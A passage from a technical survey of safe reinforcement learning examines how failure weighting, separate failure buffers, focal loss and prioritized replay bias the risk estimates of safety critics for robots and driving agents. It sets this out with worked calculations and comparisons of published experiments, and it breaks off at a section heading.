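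$$Q_n = 1-\left(\frac{1-p}{wp+1-p}\right)^{n}.$$

For a risk of 2% per step and a weight of 10, this gives:

| Steps | True total risk | Estimate, weight applied once | Estimate, weight applied at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The third column describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of whole runs. It always multiplies the odds of failure by 10, while the bootstrapping critic multiplies them by 14 over five steps and by 80 over twenty.

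Because the factor depends on how the risk is spread over time, the critic can rank actions in the wrong order. An action with an immediate risk of 10% and none afterwards gets an estimate of 0.53. An action with a 2% risk in each of five steps is slightly safer, with a total risk of 9.6%, but gets 0.60. Any threshold that blocks the first action also blocks the second.

The inflation also makes a penalty stricter than the designer intended. If SQRL's tolerated risk is 10%, the policy has to bring the critic's estimate down to 0.1. In the five-step example, the estimate only gets that low when the true total risk is about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of what the designer meant to allow.

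Giving failures more weight inflates risk estimates only when outcomes depend on chance. If an action always ends in a crash, or never does, all its records have the same outcome, so weighting them differently doesn't change the estimate. Randomness in the policy doesn't cause inflation either, as long as the critic samples a new next action from the current policy each time it computes a target. A weighted critic may therefore look accurate in a simulator with little noise but overestimate risk on a physical robot whose wheels slip.

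### Weights that leave the estimates alone

A weight that depends only on the state and the action does not cause this inflation. If the critic is a table with a separate value for each state–action pair, training minimises each pair's average error separately. Multiplying that error by 10 does not change the value that minimises it. For example, if a designer replayed every record from within a metre of the wall ten times as often, including the runs that stopped in time, the table would converge to the same values.

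Such a weight still affects a network that has to compromise between states. If the network gives the oil and the dry floor the same estimate, a weight of 9 on every oil record, whatever its outcome, makes the two surfaces count equally, and the estimate is 0.25. But a network that can tell the surfaces apart learns the correct risk of 0.5 for the oil and zero for the dry floor, with or without the weight.

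Whether replaying failures more often acts as a weight on states can depend on where the critic attaches the cost. In SQRL's equation, the cost belongs to the state in which a record starts. A record that starts in contact with the wall has a target of 1 whatever happens next, so replaying contact records more often is a weight on states. The first failure signal arrives sooner, without inflating a tabular critic's estimates, but still takes as long to reach earlier states. Many other critics attach the cost to the transition, so the last record before contact has the target of 1. Replaying that record more often inflates the estimate for any action that only sometimes ends in contact.

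### Bias on purpose

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, use the distortion deliberately. They study Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores the expected long-term reward of each state–action pair in a table. At each update, their version either learns from a new step or, with probability $v$, replays an old one. They prove that if the replay probabilities converge, the algorithm converges to the correct values for an altered environment in which the replayed outcomes are more common than in the real one.

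Their replay rule favours actions whose immediate reward varies a lot. It picks among the recorded outcomes of such an action with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta r}$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward. They set $\beta=5$, which makes an outcome that is one point worse about 150 times as likely to be replayed, so the algorithm almost always replays the worst outcome it has seen for that action.

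In their first test, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 5 cells. Some moves on the shortest path win 100 points with probability 0.6 and lose 100 with probability 0.4. These moves gain 20 points on average, so ordinary Q-learning takes them. If half of the updates for such a move come from replayed losses, the apparent probability of losing rises to 0.7, and the apparent average falls to a loss of 40. With biased replay, the agent took a longer route that avoided these moves.

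In the second test, the agent walks beside a cliff, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. The agent trained with ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge, while the one trained with biased replay kept farther away. Szlak and Shamir also tried two older methods for cautious learning, one that weights bad surprises more heavily than good ones and one that plans for the worst case. Each found a safe route in only one of the two grids.

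These experiments show that replay can make a policy cautious without changing its objective. They provide little evidence about missed dangers, because the table estimates reward instead of risk and the paper shows the chosen routes but not how often the agent fell. For a cost critic, the method would also change what the estimate means. A designer who sets a threshold of 0.1 wants to block actions that fail more than one time in ten, but a value of 0.1 in the altered world no longer corresponds to that failure rate.

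### Targets of −1 and 25

Some reachability critics include a similar correction without an explicit weight. Keswani and colleagues assign −1 to a step without cost and 25 to a step with cost. They take the use of a small negative number for safety and a positive one for a violation from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues.

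If an action leads to a violation in the next step with probability $p$ and is otherwise safe, the average target is

$$25p-(1-p)=26p-1 .$$

The critic rates the action as infeasible when this is positive, which happens once the risk exceeds 1/26, or 3.8%. With targets of −1 and 1, the cut-off would be 50%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would need a weight of 25 on its unsafe examples to get the 3.8% cut-off.

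Unlike a weight on outcomes, this correction does not compound. For a fixed policy with no discount, the critic's value is $26P-1$, where $P$ is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A 2% risk of violation per step over five steps gives a value of 1.5, which corresponds to the true total risk of 9.6%. The larger target also scales the errors on safe and unsafe examples by the same factor, so it only changes the violation probability at which the critic's value is zero and does not make the network fit failures more closely.

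With a discount, the zero point also determines how far in advance the critic can flag a violation. A violation that is certain to occur in $k$ steps has the value $26\gamma^k-1$. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Keswani and colleagues use, the value is positive up to 324 steps before the violation. With a target of 1 instead of 25, it would be positive only up to 68 steps before.

The target of 25 also affects how the critic rates states. The critic should rate a state by its safest recorded actions, so the loss for the state's value gives a weight of 0.9 to recorded actions that are safer than the current estimate and 0.1 to more dangerous ones. The high target counteracts this weighting. Suppose some share of the recorded actions in a state leads straight to a violation and the rest are perfectly safe. The state's value turns positive once that share exceeds 26%, so the critic can classify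 a state as infeasible even though nearly three quarters of the recorded actions there are safe. With a target of 1, the share would have to exceed 90%. The critic raised false alarms on 9% to 32% of safe steps, and this effect may account for some of them, although nobody has tested this.

Keswani and colleagues use 25 for every task and do not compare it with other values. Their critic still missed 12% to 26% of the steps labeled unsafe in hindsight in the three tasks with violations. A low cut-off does not help when the critic's estimate for a dangerous action is close to −1.

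### A separate buffer for failures

To test whether rebalancing reduces missed dangers, researchers would train the same network on the same data with and without rebalancing, then compare how many dangers each version misses at the same false-alarm rate. The papers that train critics with rebalancing don't report this comparison.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall. They keep safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and fill each batch with 20% safe and 80% unsafe records, a ratio given only in the appendix.

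If every training batch has the same share of unsafe records, the weight on those records rises as the policy improves. When 1% of the robot's records are unsafe, a batch with 80% unsafe records weights each one about 400 times as heavily as a safe record. If the unsafe share of the robot's records falls to 0.1%, the weight rises to about 4,000, and the true risk behind a critic output of 0.5 drops from 0.25% to 0.025%. The same action can therefore look more dangerous later in training even though its risk has not changed.

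Ju and colleagues write that replaying old failures helps maintain calibration and reduce missed dangers. They did not measure calibration, and the arithmetic suggests it gets worse. The claim about missed dangers is more plausible, mainly because a separate buffer keeps failures that an ordinary one would discard. In the earlier corridor robot example, the full buffer dropped its 500 early violations and kept about 100. A separate buffer would still have all of them, and they are distinct failures rather than copies of the same few.

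The critic gets its labels without bootstrapping. A record is unsafe if the robot falls within the next $H$ steps and safe otherwise, so one fall marks several earlier records as unsafe. The weight on failures does not compound, because the critic learns a single yes-or-no prediction for the whole horizon. A further term in the loss ties the estimates of successive states together. Each unsafe record's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for every step between it and the fall.

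Choosing the horizon is difficult because the critic learns to miss dangers if it is too short and to raise false alarms if it is too long. The paper's list of settings gives five steps, which is a tenth of a second at its 50 steps per second. If the corridor robot coasts towards the wall at 4 metres per second, it covers 0.4 metres in that time. Labels with this horizon would mark it as safe between 0.8 and 0.4 metres from the wall, where a crash is already certain. With 25 steps, or half a second, they would mark it as unsafe from 2 metres on, although braking would still work until 0.8 metres.

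Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that 25 was the best compromise. With 1 step the robot fell more often under strong disturbances, and with 50 the filter became too restrictive, which reduced reward and sometimes success. They did not test other batch ratios or a single shared buffer.

A long horizon also makes old failures misleading. A record from an early policy may be labeled "unsafe" only because that policy acted badly afterward. The label stays in the buffer after the policy improves, whereas a bootstrapping critic would recompute the target with the current policy's next action.

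The closest the paper comes to measuring missed dangers is its comparison with SafeFall, the fall predictor. In the terms used here, the results for the last five steps were:

| | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| False-negative rate, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False-alarm rate, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False-alarm rate, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |

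The new critic missed fewer dangers than SafeFall but raised between four and five times as many false alarms. A more sensitive threshold would also make SafeFall miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms, so the comparison does not show which critic separates danger from safety better. The critics also differ in much more than their sampling, since SafeFall uses different labels and the new critic averages the more pessimistic of its five networks.

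A critic that is wrong on 8% of unsafe cases and 7.4% of safe ones must be right at least 92% of the time, but the paper reports 62% accuracy on flat ground. At least one of these figures must measure something other than its name suggests, so they need some caution.

The new critic's clearest advantage is early warning. On flat ground, it flagged falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. A critic trained on five-step labels would be unlikely to warn that early, so this test probably used a longer horizon than the one listed in the settings. If so, the longer horizon alone could explain the gain.

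### Replaying rescues

*Real-DRL* also uses two buffers. A controller based on a physical model takes over whenever the system leaves an inner safe region and hands back control once the system returns. One buffer contains the learning agent's own steps and the other contains the controller's rescues, so neither is a collection of failures.

The mix in each batch depends on where the system is at that moment. Let $V(s)$ be a measure of danger that is 0 at the system's target state and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid inside the permitted region. The share of the batch that comes from the rescue buffer is

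$$\min\{1,\ \rho_1V(s)+\rho_2\},$$

rounded up to a whole number of examples. The agent thus trains mostly on rescues when it is close to needing one.

The two constants determine how much the mix varies, and the paper's experiments use very different values. For a simulated four-legged robot on rough terrain, $\rho_1$ is 0.01 and $\rho_2$ is 0.05. The share then stays between 5% and 6% everywhere inside the ellipsoid (26 to 31 examples in a batch of 512), so it barely changes as danger increases. For a cart that balances a pole, the values are 10 and 0.1. The share starts at 10% and reaches 100% when $V$ is 0.09. Since $V$ grows with the square of the distance, this happens only 30% of the way to the edge.

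The researchers tested the sampling rule on the cart and pole. The agent spent 90% of its training in conditions close to those it had already learned and 10% in an unfamiliar corner case, where it was then tested without the rescue controller. An agent trained with the rule stayed within the limits more reliably than one trained from a single buffer. The evidence, which consists of reward curves and the paths from five random starting states, shows a better policy, at least in this one system, but does not include a rate of missed dangers.

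Unlike replaying failures, the sampling rule should cause little or no inflation, because whether a record goes into the rescue buffer depends on which controller was in charge, not on how the step turned out. But the rule would not be enough for a cost critic. The rescue controller is there to prevent violations, so data from its successes would contain many dangerous-looking states and almost no bad outcomes. The critic in *Real-DRL* estimates reward, so it does not have to learn which of those states lead to violations.

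### Extra weight in a learned simulator

Shmueli and Shperberg trained their simulator to predict costs without giving rare costs extra weight. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also trains a simulator to predict future states and their costs, but it multiplies the loss on unsafe steps by a constant.

The paper compares several weights on two navigation tasks over one million and two million steps. In both tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards. The weight affected how quickly the cost fell, and a higher weight "might aid" the reduction. The researchers suspect that the weight compensates for the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, and they recommend tuning it for each environment.

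The comparison reports the cost per episode but not how many unsafe steps the simulator failed to predict. A higher weight could have helped the simulator recognise hazards. It could also have made the simulator overestimate cost everywhere, so that the agent behaved as if the cost limit were lower. In the same paper, lowering the limit on these tasks moves the cost closer to zero and tends to reduce the reward. Separating the two explanations would require checking the simulator's predictions against recorded costs.

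Another experiment in the paper suggests that the weight is not the most important factor. When the researchers removed the part of training in which the simulator reconstructs the robot's observations, the cost did not fall at all. A simulator cannot learn the cost of a hazard it is unable to represent, however heavily that hazard is weighted.

### Copies add no new failures

When the corridor robot had only five recorded crashes, the farthest was 0.67 metres from the wall, and the critic placed the safety boundary 7 centimetres too close to the wall. Storing ten copies of each crash does not change that farthest distance, though adding new crashes to the buffer could. Copying also cannot help when an action with a small risk has never failed in the data, because there are no failures of that action to copy.

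Heavy oversampling can also lead the network to memorise the violations. If a buffer of a million transitions contains 100 violations and half of each 256-transition batch is violations, 10,000 updates draw each violation 12,800 times and each other transition about once. The network may fit these 100 violations closely and still fail to recognise a new one. When Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often, their agent did no better than the standard algorithm.

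A large network can even make the weight itself irrelevant. Once it fits every example almost perfectly, the remaining loss is close to zero, and ten times almost nothing is still almost nothing. In the corridor example, let the critic's log-odds of a crash change by $k$ per metre near the boundary. If we consider only the nearest record on each side, a weight of $w$ moves the line away from the wall by about

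$$\frac{\ln w}{2k}.$$

With $k=50$ and a weight of 10, the shift is 2.3 centimetres, about a third of the error. As training continues, the network's predictions become more confident and $k$ grows. At $k=500$, the shift is 2 millimetres.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found this pattern in practice. Weights changed their deep classifiers' behaviour early in training, but the effect then faded. Penalising large parameters, which keeps $k$ from growing, restored some of it. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied that losses such as cross-entropy cause the problem because they fall exponentially as confidence grows, and that weights keep their effect under losses that fall more slowly.

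It is unclear how far this applies to cost critics. A critic that bootstraps may never fit its data perfectly because its targets keep changing, and neither may one that trains online, because it may train on most transitions only a few times. The fading is more likely with a small fixed data set, or for violations that the network has trained on thousands of times.

### Getting the probabilities back

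Where the weight does work, the critic's outputs stop being probabilities. For a classifier with a known constant weight, this is easy to undo:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)} .$$

Dividing the odds by the weight corrects the critic's output, so an output of 0.53 with a weight of 10 becomes a risk of about 10%. King and Zeng correct logistic regression in the same way when researchers have collected every war but only a sample of the peaceful years. With a fixed batch ratio, the designer also has to track the actual share of unsafe records, because the implied weight changes with it.

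The formula fails for a critic that bootstraps on weighted outcomes. With a weight of 10, an estimate of 0.60 can mean a single step with a 13% risk or five steps with a total risk of 9.6%, and the designer cannot tell which from the estimate alone. The designer would have to recalibrate the critic on recorded runs held out from its training, and those runs would need to contain enough failures to estimate the true rates.

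## Do focal losses and error-based replay help?

A weight on failures applies equally to those the critic already predicts correctly and those it misses. Focal loss and prioritized replay instead emphasise the examples the critic currently gets wrong, whether safe or unsafe. Focal loss shrinks the loss on easy examples, and prioritized replay samples examples with large errors more often.

### How focal loss works

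Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed focal loss for programs that find objects in photographs (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). Such a program checks about 100,000 candidate locations per image, and only a few contain an object. Most of the empty locations are easy to classify, but there are so many that their small losses can add up to more than the losses on the objects.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For an unsafe case this is the estimated risk, and for a safe case it is 1 minus the estimated risk. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_t$, and focal loss multiplies it by a further factor:

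$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t .$$

Here $\gamma$ is an adjustable exponent, not the discount factor. Setting it to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with an exponent of 2, which cuts the loss a hundredfold when $p_t$ is 0.9 but at most fourfold when $p_t$ is 0.5 or less.

Suppose a critic gives 9,900 safe cases a risk of 1% and 100 unsafe cases a risk of 10%. The totals for each group are:

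| | 9,900 safe cases | 100 unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99 | 230 |
| Focal loss | 0.01 | 187 |
| Slope of cross-entropy | 99 | 90 |
| Slope of focal loss | 0.03 | 110 |

A network learns from the slope of the loss, here with respect to the log-odds. Under cross-entropy, the safe cases push the estimates down about as hard as the unsafe cases push them up, so the estimates hardly move if the network can barely tell the two groups apart. Focal loss removes almost all of the downward push from the safe cases.

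A large class weight would have a similar effect in this example, but it would treat all safe cases alike. Focal loss still gives weight to safe cases that the critic rates as dangerous. For the corridor robot, thousands of records far from the wall would have almost no effect on training, while difficult records on both sides of the constraint boundary would continue to influence it.

Lin and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It does not depend on the decision threshold, so a higher score means the model ranks objects above background more reliably. Focal loss scored 34.0, compared with 31.1 for cross-entropy with the best class weight. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of hard example mining, which trains only on the examples with the highest loss.

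This is good evidence that focal loss can do more than shift a threshold, at least with a huge surplus of easy examples. But two of the settings used need care in a cost critic. With an exponent of 2, the best class weights were 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background, so the rare class needed less weight than the common one. A designer who adds focal loss and keeps a large weight on failures may therefore weight them too heavily. Lin and colleagues also set the network's initial estimates to 1%, because training with cross-entropy diverged otherwise. In a safety filter with a threshold of 0.1, the same setting would allow every action until training raised some of the critic's estimates above the threshold.

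### Outputs that move toward one half

Focal loss also changes what the outputs mean. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that its minimum does not lie at the true probability. With two classes it lies closer to one half. They also derived a formula that turns an output $q$ back into the true probability $p$:

$$p=\frac{h(q)}{h(q)+h(1-q)},\qquad h(v)=\frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma}-\gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}v\log v}.$$

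For an exponent of 2, this gives:

| True risk | Output of a perfectly trained critic |
|---|---|
| 0.26% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 85% |

A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would thus block any action with a true risk above 0.26%. It would miss fewer dangerous actions than the same filter with a cross-entropy critic, but only because its effective threshold would be about 38 times lower. Above one half the effect reverses, and a threshold of 0.9 would let through actions with a true risk of up to 99.7%. The order of the estimates stays the same, so, as with a class weight, changing the threshold on a perfectly trained cross-entropy critic would produce the same filter.

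Real networks are often overconfident, so focal loss's pull toward one half can improve their calibration. In image classification tests, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best exponent was 0 for their smallest network and 2 for their largest. It rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data. On most of 30 further data sets, however, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss.

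Their conversion formula has a related weakness because it assumes that training has reached the minimum of the focal loss over the true distribution. It made calibration worse for some large networks that had probably overfitted their labels, and a critic trained on data with only a few recorded failures could easily overfit too.

### Targets that are not labels

The original focal loss needs a yes-or-no label, but a bootstrapping critic trains on targets such as 0.73. One way to adapt it is to treat a target $y$ as part unsafe and part safe:

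$$-\big[y(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q+(1-y)\,q^{\gamma}\log(1-q)\big].$$

This version treats a target of 0.01 like an event with a probability of 1%, so it again pulls the estimate toward one half. Bootstrapping then repeats the pull at every step. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time and is otherwise harmless, the critic learns an estimate of 0.15 for it. An earlier step that always leads to this action has a target of 0.15, and its estimate becomes 0.35. One step before that, the estimate is 0.44. Ignoring the discount, the true risk is 1% at all three steps.

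*MATA-Former & SIICU* (2026) tested this version, with an added class weight, on risk scores for intensive-care patients. Focal loss never beat plain squared error across a wide range of exponents and class weights. Its pull toward one half may explain this, because squared error has its minimum at the target. Like a cost critic's targets, the risk scores were between 0 and 1 and mostly zero, but they were fixed, so the distortion could not build up from step to step.

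Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Focal Loss*, proposed a better version, Quality Focal Loss, which measures difficulty by the distance between the estimate and its target:

$$-|y-q|^{\gamma}\big[y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q)\big].$$

For a fixed target $y$, the loss is smallest at $q=y$. In the example, the action with the 1% risk still gets an estimate of 0.15, because the formula reduces to ordinary focal loss when the targets are 0 and 1. But the two earlier steps now also get 0.15 instead of 0.35 and 0.44. In a simulator without randomness, the distortion would disappear. In object detection, raising the exponent from 0, which is plain cross-entropy on the same targets, to 2 increased average precision from 37.6 to 39.9.

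*Dynamic Label Assignment for Object Detection* (2022) describes varifocal loss, which weights each positive example by its target. This suits object detection, where a high target marks a well-placed box. In a bootstrapping critic, this weighting could make missed dangers harder to correct. If the critic wrongly estimates the next state's risk at 0.02, the current record gets a target of about 0.02 and therefore almost no weight.

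### Wrong labels

Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Some of those examples have large errors because their labels are wrong.

Focal loss can amplify the effect of wrong labels. For example, a safe state may be labelled "unsafe" because an old policy drove badly afterwards. If the critic correctly rates that state at 1% risk, its record contributes as much cross-entropy loss as 458 correctly labelled safe records with the same rating. Under focal loss with an exponent of 2, it contributes as much as 4.5 million such records. Ju and colleagues instead give less weight to records further from a fall, because those labels are less reliable.

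That mistake causes false alarms, but bootstrapping also produces targets that understate danger. Suppose the corridor robot's critic has learned from similar crashes that coasting at 0.3 metres from the wall has a risk of 0.9. If its estimate for the next state is still zero, the target for this record is zero too. Focal loss then treats the record as a difficult safe example and keeps 81% of its loss, while keeping almost none of the loss from easy examples, so training lowers a correct risk estimate.

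### Evidence on missed detections

The best-known attempt to reduce missed dangers with a focal loss is *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024). It gives each pedestrian a criticality $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, based on the distance to the car and the earliest time at which the two could collide, and lowers the focal loss's exponent from 2 to $2-\kappa$. For a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 whom the detector already recognises with a probability of 0.9, this makes the loss ten times larger.

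They tested two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on street scenes with 159 pedestrians in the critical zone, which means less than 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. The recall figures correspond to these numbers of missed pedestrians:

| Loss | RetinaNet recall | Missed | FCOS recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.881 | 19 | 0.918 | 13 |
| Focal, exponent 1 | 0.899 | 16 | 0.830 | 27 |
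| Safety-adapted | 0.906 | 15 | 0.950 | 8 |

Recall rose by 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points over the standard focal loss, which means each detector found four or five more pedestrians. Overall precision stayed within one percentage point, so a general increase in false alarms probably does not explain the gain. Lyssenko and colleagues could not measure precision in the critical zone alone, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no true distance or speed.

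Every version in the comparison used focal loss and none used cross-entropy, so it doesn't show that focal loss itself reduces missed dangers. The adaptation weakens the focal effect for the pedestrians who matter most. For RetinaNet, using an exponent of 1 for every pedestrian accounted for most of the gain, but the same change made FCOS much worse.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of focal loss in a cost critic or a robot failure predictor. Recent systems mostly use other corrections, such as Ju and colleagues' separate buffers. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow language instructions, weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. *CoFreeVLA* (2026), which estimates collision risk for a two-armed robot, oversamples near misses and gives more weight to false negatives. This weighting depends on the model's current errors, as in focal loss,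 but only false negatives get the extra weight.

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) combines cross-entropy with squared error to predict when an object will fall off a plate carried by a robot arm. It replays failed runs with an emergency stop at different times to find the last moment when stopping still prevents the fall. The target risk is 0.5 at that moment and 1 at the fall. These targets come from experiments rather than from the network's own estimates, so *PREFAIL* would be a good place to test Quality Focal Loss.

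*A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) comes closer to testing an error-based penalty. It trains a collision model with an added penalty for predicting free space between two parts that are touching or overlapping. After equal training, this model made fewer such errors than a competing model with a symmetric loss, although both had distance errors of about 2.4 centimetres near contact. The two models also represent geometry differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference, and it may have caused more false alarms.

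A proper test would compare missed detections under cross-entropy and focal loss at the same false-alarm rate. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a suitable measure, recall computed only on near misses and collisions.

### How prioritized replay works

Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritized replay in 2016. It ranks each stored transition by the size of its temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

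$$P_i=\frac{|\delta_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_j|\delta_j|^{\alpha}} .$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, every transition is equally likely to be drawn. In the earlier example, the 9,900 safe cases have errors of 0.01 and the 100 unsafe ones have errors of 0.9. With $\alpha=1$, the unsafe cases make up 48% of the draws instead of 1%. With $\alpha=0.5$, they make up 9%.

To correct for the uneven sampling, the method multiplies each update by

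$$w_i=\frac{1}{(NP_i)^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer and $\beta$ rises toward 1 during training. At $\beta=1$ the correction is complete. Training draws each unsafe case 48 times as often as uniform sampling would, but each draw counts only a forty-eighth as much. The average update is then the same as under uniform sampling, so prioritization can make learning faster or steadier but does not change the estimates it aims for. While $\beta$ is below 1, it changes them too.

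### The hidden cubic loss

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, worked out what happens without the correction. For squared error, the gradient is the error times the gradient of the network's output. Drawing examples in proportion to their error multiplies this by the error once more, which gives the gradient of a cubic loss. For some constant $c$,

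$$c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{prioritized}}\Big[\nabla\tfrac12(q-y)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}\Big[\nabla\tfrac13|q-y|^3\Big].$$

This holds for $\alpha=1$ and up-to-date priorities.

Squared error has its minimum at the true probability of a violation, but the cubic loss does not. For an action that fails with probability $p$, setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

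A true risk of 1% becomes an estimate of 9%, and a risk of 90% becomes 75%. As with focal loss, the estimates move toward 50%. A filter with a threshold of 10% would block actions with a true risk above 1.2%.

The distortion grows if every step involves chance. With a 2% risk of violation at each of five steps, the true total risk is 0.096, but the cubic loss gives an estimate of 0.49 and a fixed weight of 10 on violations gives 0.60. If each state leads to a single known next state, the cubic loss is minimized at the target, and the estimates are correct.

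Pan and colleagues also proved that the cubic loss can reduce large errors faster than squared error early in training. In their example, 1,000 examples start with an error of 2 each, and the cubic loss reduces the total error from 2,000 to 570 sooner. A probability critic's errors never exceed 1, and below 1 the cubic loss has a smaller slope than squared error, so the theorem doesn't imply a gain at equal step sizes. But prioritized sampling also divides by the average error, which makes its steps larger when most errors are tiny, so a missed danger can still affect training much more than under uniform sampling.

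### A test in urban driving

Ranking transitions by reward error alone can neglect a danger that hardly affects the reward. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, rank them by both errors for a simulated car in recorded city traffic. They introduced prioritized replay because the costs were close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. The priority is

$$\omega_r|\delta_r|+\omega_c|\delta_c|,\qquad \omega_r=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\quad \omega_c=\frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

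where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the reward and cost errors. Their ratio $\rho=\delta_r/\delta_c$ has a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 5.

The larger error gets the larger weight, so the cost error can have little effect on the priority. If the reward error is 5, a cost error of 0.5 raises the priority only from 4.17 to 4.25. Reward errors this much larger than cost errors are plausible, because arrival earns a reward of 25 while the cost combines risk and harm values between 0 and 1. A collision would also produce a large reward error, because it carries a penalty of 10 or 15, but a near miss might not.

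Li and Okhrin trained the car with and without prioritized replay and tested it in 75 new scenarios. In one mode, the cost covered the risk to everyone on the road, and in the other only the risk to the car itself. The average estimated risk to other road users was:

| Risk included in the cost | Cost limit | With prioritized replay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
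| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| Own car only | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Own car only | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| Own car only | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Prioritized replay reduced this risk in five of six comparisons, and the risk to the car itself showed the same pattern. The results are encouraging but noisy, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.14. They measure how the car drove and don't show how many dangers its critic missed. The experiment changed the sampling for the policy and both critics, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

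### Failures that replay overlooks

A temporal-difference error measures how much two successive estimates differ, not how far they are from the true value. If the critic assigns a risk of 0.02 to both the current state and the next one, the error is almost zero, even if a crash is already certain. Prioritized replay then gives this transition low priority, as if the critic had already learned the danger.

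Outdated priorities can make this worse. The usual method gives new records the highest priority and recalculates a record's priority only when training draws it. Suppose the corridor robot crashes, and training soon draws the record at 0.3 metres. The estimate for the next state, at 0.1 metres, is still zero, so the error is zero and the priority drops. When the estimate at 0.1 metres later rises to 0.9, the error at 0.3 metres becomes 0.81, but the stored priority is still close to zero.

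In a buffer of a million transitions, uniform sampling with batches of 256 would draw this record about once every 3,900 batches. If its stored priority is 1/200 of the average, prioritized sampling with $\alpha=1$ would draw it about once every 780,000 batches. Setting a minimum priority for every record would limit the delay. Better still, the designer could raise the preceding record's priority whenever an estimate changes.

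Pan and colleagues found that outdated priorities made training less effective. They trained a small network to fit a curve that oscillates quickly in one half and slowly in the other. Updating only the priorities of the examples just drawn worked significantly worse than updating every priority after each batch. They found the same in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Updating every priority usually takes too much computation when the buffer is large.

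Error-based replay can sample only recorded failures, even with perfect priorities. When Pan and colleagues cut the curve-fitting data to 400 examples, the advantage of fully updated priorities over uniform sampling shrank considerably. Their own method uses a model of the environment to search for states with large errors and generate new transitions from them. This would help a cost critic only if the model can predict the failures missing from the buffer.

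## Does collecting data near the estimated boundary help?

Reweighting and replay reuse existing records, whereas active sampling involves choosing where to collect new ones. The obvious place is near the constraint boundary, where ordinary data are scarce.

Testing near the estimated boundary can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the corridor robot always drives at 4 metres per second, and a designer wants to find the shortest distance from which it can still stop, knowing only that this is between 0 and 2 metres. After $N$ trials at random distances, the gap between the farthest crash and the closest safe stop averages about $2/N$ of the range, so ten trials narrow it to just under 40 centimetres. Bisection places each trial in the middle of the remaining gap, which leaves $2^{-N}$ of the range after $N$ trials. Ten trials then narrow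 the gap to about 2 millimetres, whereas random sampling would need about 2,000 trials to reach the same precision.

Bisection works only if the labels contain no noise and the robot can start a trial anywhere. A single wrong label makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary, and later trials never return to it. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten labels are all right is 35%.

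The saving is also less useful when the state has many variables. Suppose the designer divides every variable except distance into 100 levels and wants to locate the boundary to within 1% for each combination. Bisection takes 7 trials per combination, and random sampling takes about 200. With two variables, including distance, that is 700 trials instead of 20,000. With eight, it is $7\times10^{14}$ instead of $2\times10^{16}$, and both are impossible. A neural network needs far fewer trials because it generalises between similar states, but its generalisations can be wrong in states that nobody has tested.

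### The straddle rule

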